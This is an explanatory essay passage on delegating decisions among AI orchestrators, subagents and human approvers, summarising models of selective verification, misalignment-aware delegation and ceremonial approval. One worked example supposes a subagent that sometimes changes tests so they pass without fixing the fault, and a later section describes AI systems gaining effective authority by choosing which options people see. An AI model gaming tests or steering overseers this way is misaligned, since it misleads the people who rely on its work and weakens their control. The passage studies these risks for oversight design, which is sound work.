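In another experiment, Anthropic divided the relevant facts among several agents. According to 冷眸, the groups chose the best option at most about 85% of the time, less often than a single agent that had all the facts. Dividing information between agents can therefore lead to worse decisions, whichever agent makes them.

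### When the orchestrator is the weak point

An orchestrator with the right to decide may also decide badly. Zhu and colleagues traced failures in four kinds of agent system, which did research, wrote code, operated websites and retrieved documents. The orchestrator caused a substantial majority of the failures, and the subagents caused 32.4%.

This weakens the case for sending every decision to the orchestrator but doesn't establish that subagents should decide. The orchestrator's job was to divide the task and choose which subagent to call next, and some agent would still have to do this if subagents could merge their own work. It can also be hard to tell which agent caused a failure. If the first subagent doesn't mention the ten-minute delay and the orchestrator approves the cache, either could be at fault.

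### Choosing what to check

An orchestrator that can't check everything can check selectively. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) models nine subagents that vote on a yes-or-no question and an orchestrator that can accept the majority's answer or ask a verifier to decide. The results are exact calculations from the mathematical model and were not produced by running live agents.

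Each subagent is normally wrong 20% of the time, but in one case out of ten they all rely on the same flawed evidence and most of them are wrong. The verifier is wrong 2% of the time. The table shows the share of wrong final answers when the verifier checks about a quarter of cases.

| Subagents' error rate with flawed evidence | No checks | Checking the closest votes | Checking at random | Checking where the expected gain is largest |
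|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11.6% | 7.9% | 9.1% | 7.9% |
| 90% | 11.8% | 10.0% | 9.4% | 6.7% |

Checking close votes works best in the first row. In the second row it is worse than checking at random, because the flawed evidence now often makes all nine subagents agree on the wrong answer. Unanimous votes there are wrong 24% of the time, so the orchestrator should check them first. The verifier also needs better evidence than the subagents have. If it is always wrong when the subagents share flawed evidence, checking every case leaves 11.8% of answers wrong in the first row, slightly more than checking none.

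The same model includes a comparison between deciding and reporting. Suppose the nine subagents work in three groups of three, each with a leader. If each leader passes on only the group's verdict, the orchestrator can get the wrong majority. For example, if two subagents in each of the first two groups vote in favour and none in the third do, two of the three groups are in favour, but only four of the nine subagents are. If each leader reports the number of votes instead, the orchestrator always recovers the true majority. When none of the evidence is flawed, reporting the votes reduces the error rate from 3.0% to 2.0%. The leaders here have no bias and no knowledge beyond the votes, so letting them decide can only lose information.

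### Delegating when the bias is unknown

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the superior knows how closely her subordinate's interests match hers, and in Dessein's she knows his bias. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) consider this unrealistic for AI systems. The superior in their framework is uncertain about both what the subordinate believes and what he wants.

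They first ask when she should be willing to let him make every possible decision, which they call *universal delegation*. If the two want the same things, this requires her to totally trust his beliefs. That is, whenever she learns that he expects something to be worth at least a certain amount, she expects it to be worth at least that much too.

If they may want different things, the condition is much stricter. Whenever she would prefer one action to another after learning exactly what he believes and wants, he must prefer it too. Near-perfect alignment is necessary because she has to be willing to hand over every possible decision, and if they disagree about even one pair of actions, some decision will depend on that disagreement. The proof assumes that he is certain of his own beliefs and aims, and that the possible actions are varied enough.

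Delegating only certain kinds of decision requires much less. Suppose a subagent repairs the fault in 90% of tasks, which saves an engineer an hour each time. In 5% it achieves nothing, and in another 5% it changes the tests so that they pass without repairing the fault, which takes three hours to find and undo. On average it saves 0.90 − 0.15, or 0.75 hours. An orchestrator that chooses a repair without reading the files succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise does no harm, so it saves 0.60 hours on average. The orchestrator should therefore delegate if a hidden fault would take less than six hours to find and undo. If a hidden fault in the payment code would take 20 hours, delegation loses 0.10 hours on average, and the orchestrator should choose the repair itself.

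For a single task, it makes no difference whether every subagent changes the tests one time in twenty or one subagent in twenty always does. Over many tasks it matters, because the orchestrator could identify the bad subagent and stop using it.

Herrmann and colleagues also consider the subordinate's *reach*, meaning the actions available to him. A subagent that can work on the live database may solve problems that the orchestrator couldn't attempt, but it may also face dangerous choices that wouldn't otherwise arise. Because the superior and the subordinate may face different decisions, she has to compare how well she would handle hers with how well he would handle his. A capable subordinate with some bias can be better than a perfectly aligned one who can do very little.

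Their results compare delegation with deciding alone, not with asking for a report. In one of their examples, a superior may buy a bet that pays $1 if it rains, and she thinks there is a 50% chance of rain. Her subordinate will put the chance at either 60% or 40%. She knows he is badly underconfident, and that it always rains when he says 60% and never rains when he says 40%. She does at least as well by letting him choose as by choosing on her own, whatever the bet's price. But he never buys at 90 cents. If she asked for his estimate instead, she would buy whenever he said 60% and gain 10 cents each time.

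### When people approve an AI's proposals

The person above the orchestrator usually has formal authority too. In Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams*, people set the strategy and the company's model, Claude, carries out the work. Whether those people also control the outcome depends on what they can judge in the proposals they receive.

Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, distinguish formal authority from effective influence in research that people and AI do together. An AI that selects which hypotheses and evidence a scientist sees can shape the decision without having the right to make it. They argue that human approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and any objections, ask for further checks, and overrule the recommendation in practice. Otherwise the approval may be ceremonial, and the person may take the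 blame for something they couldn't control. Explanations or confidence scores aren't enough, since they haven't reliably improved how well people and AI perform together.

A high approval rate doesn't show whether approval is ceremonial. Suppose an orchestrator sends a manager 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are bad. A careful manager who rejects exactly those 50 approves 95%. A manager who reads nothing and rejects 50 at random also approves 95%, but lets through about 47 bad ones. A company could tell the two apart by planting proposals it knows are bad and counting how many the manager rejects, much as Smyth and colleagues planted defects to test agents.

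Even a careful manager can choose only among the options she knows about. Park's *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to companies that use AI for advice, and argues that a system that proposes the options can gain real authority while managers keep the right to sign off. The company that trained the model also has influence, because its training limits which recommendations the model will make. Park gave models 20 business decisions with two options each and varied the circumstances to see whether the recommendation would change. After alignment training, which adjusts a model towards its developer's values, Meta's Llama was much less able to change its recommendation. Leading commercial models were at least as rigid.

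A manager can reject such a recommendation, but she still won't have the alternative that the model left out. If she has no time to develop one herself, rejection means doing nothing, so she will approve any proposal that seems better than doing nothing, as the pump company's chief executive does when the only other choice is no plant.
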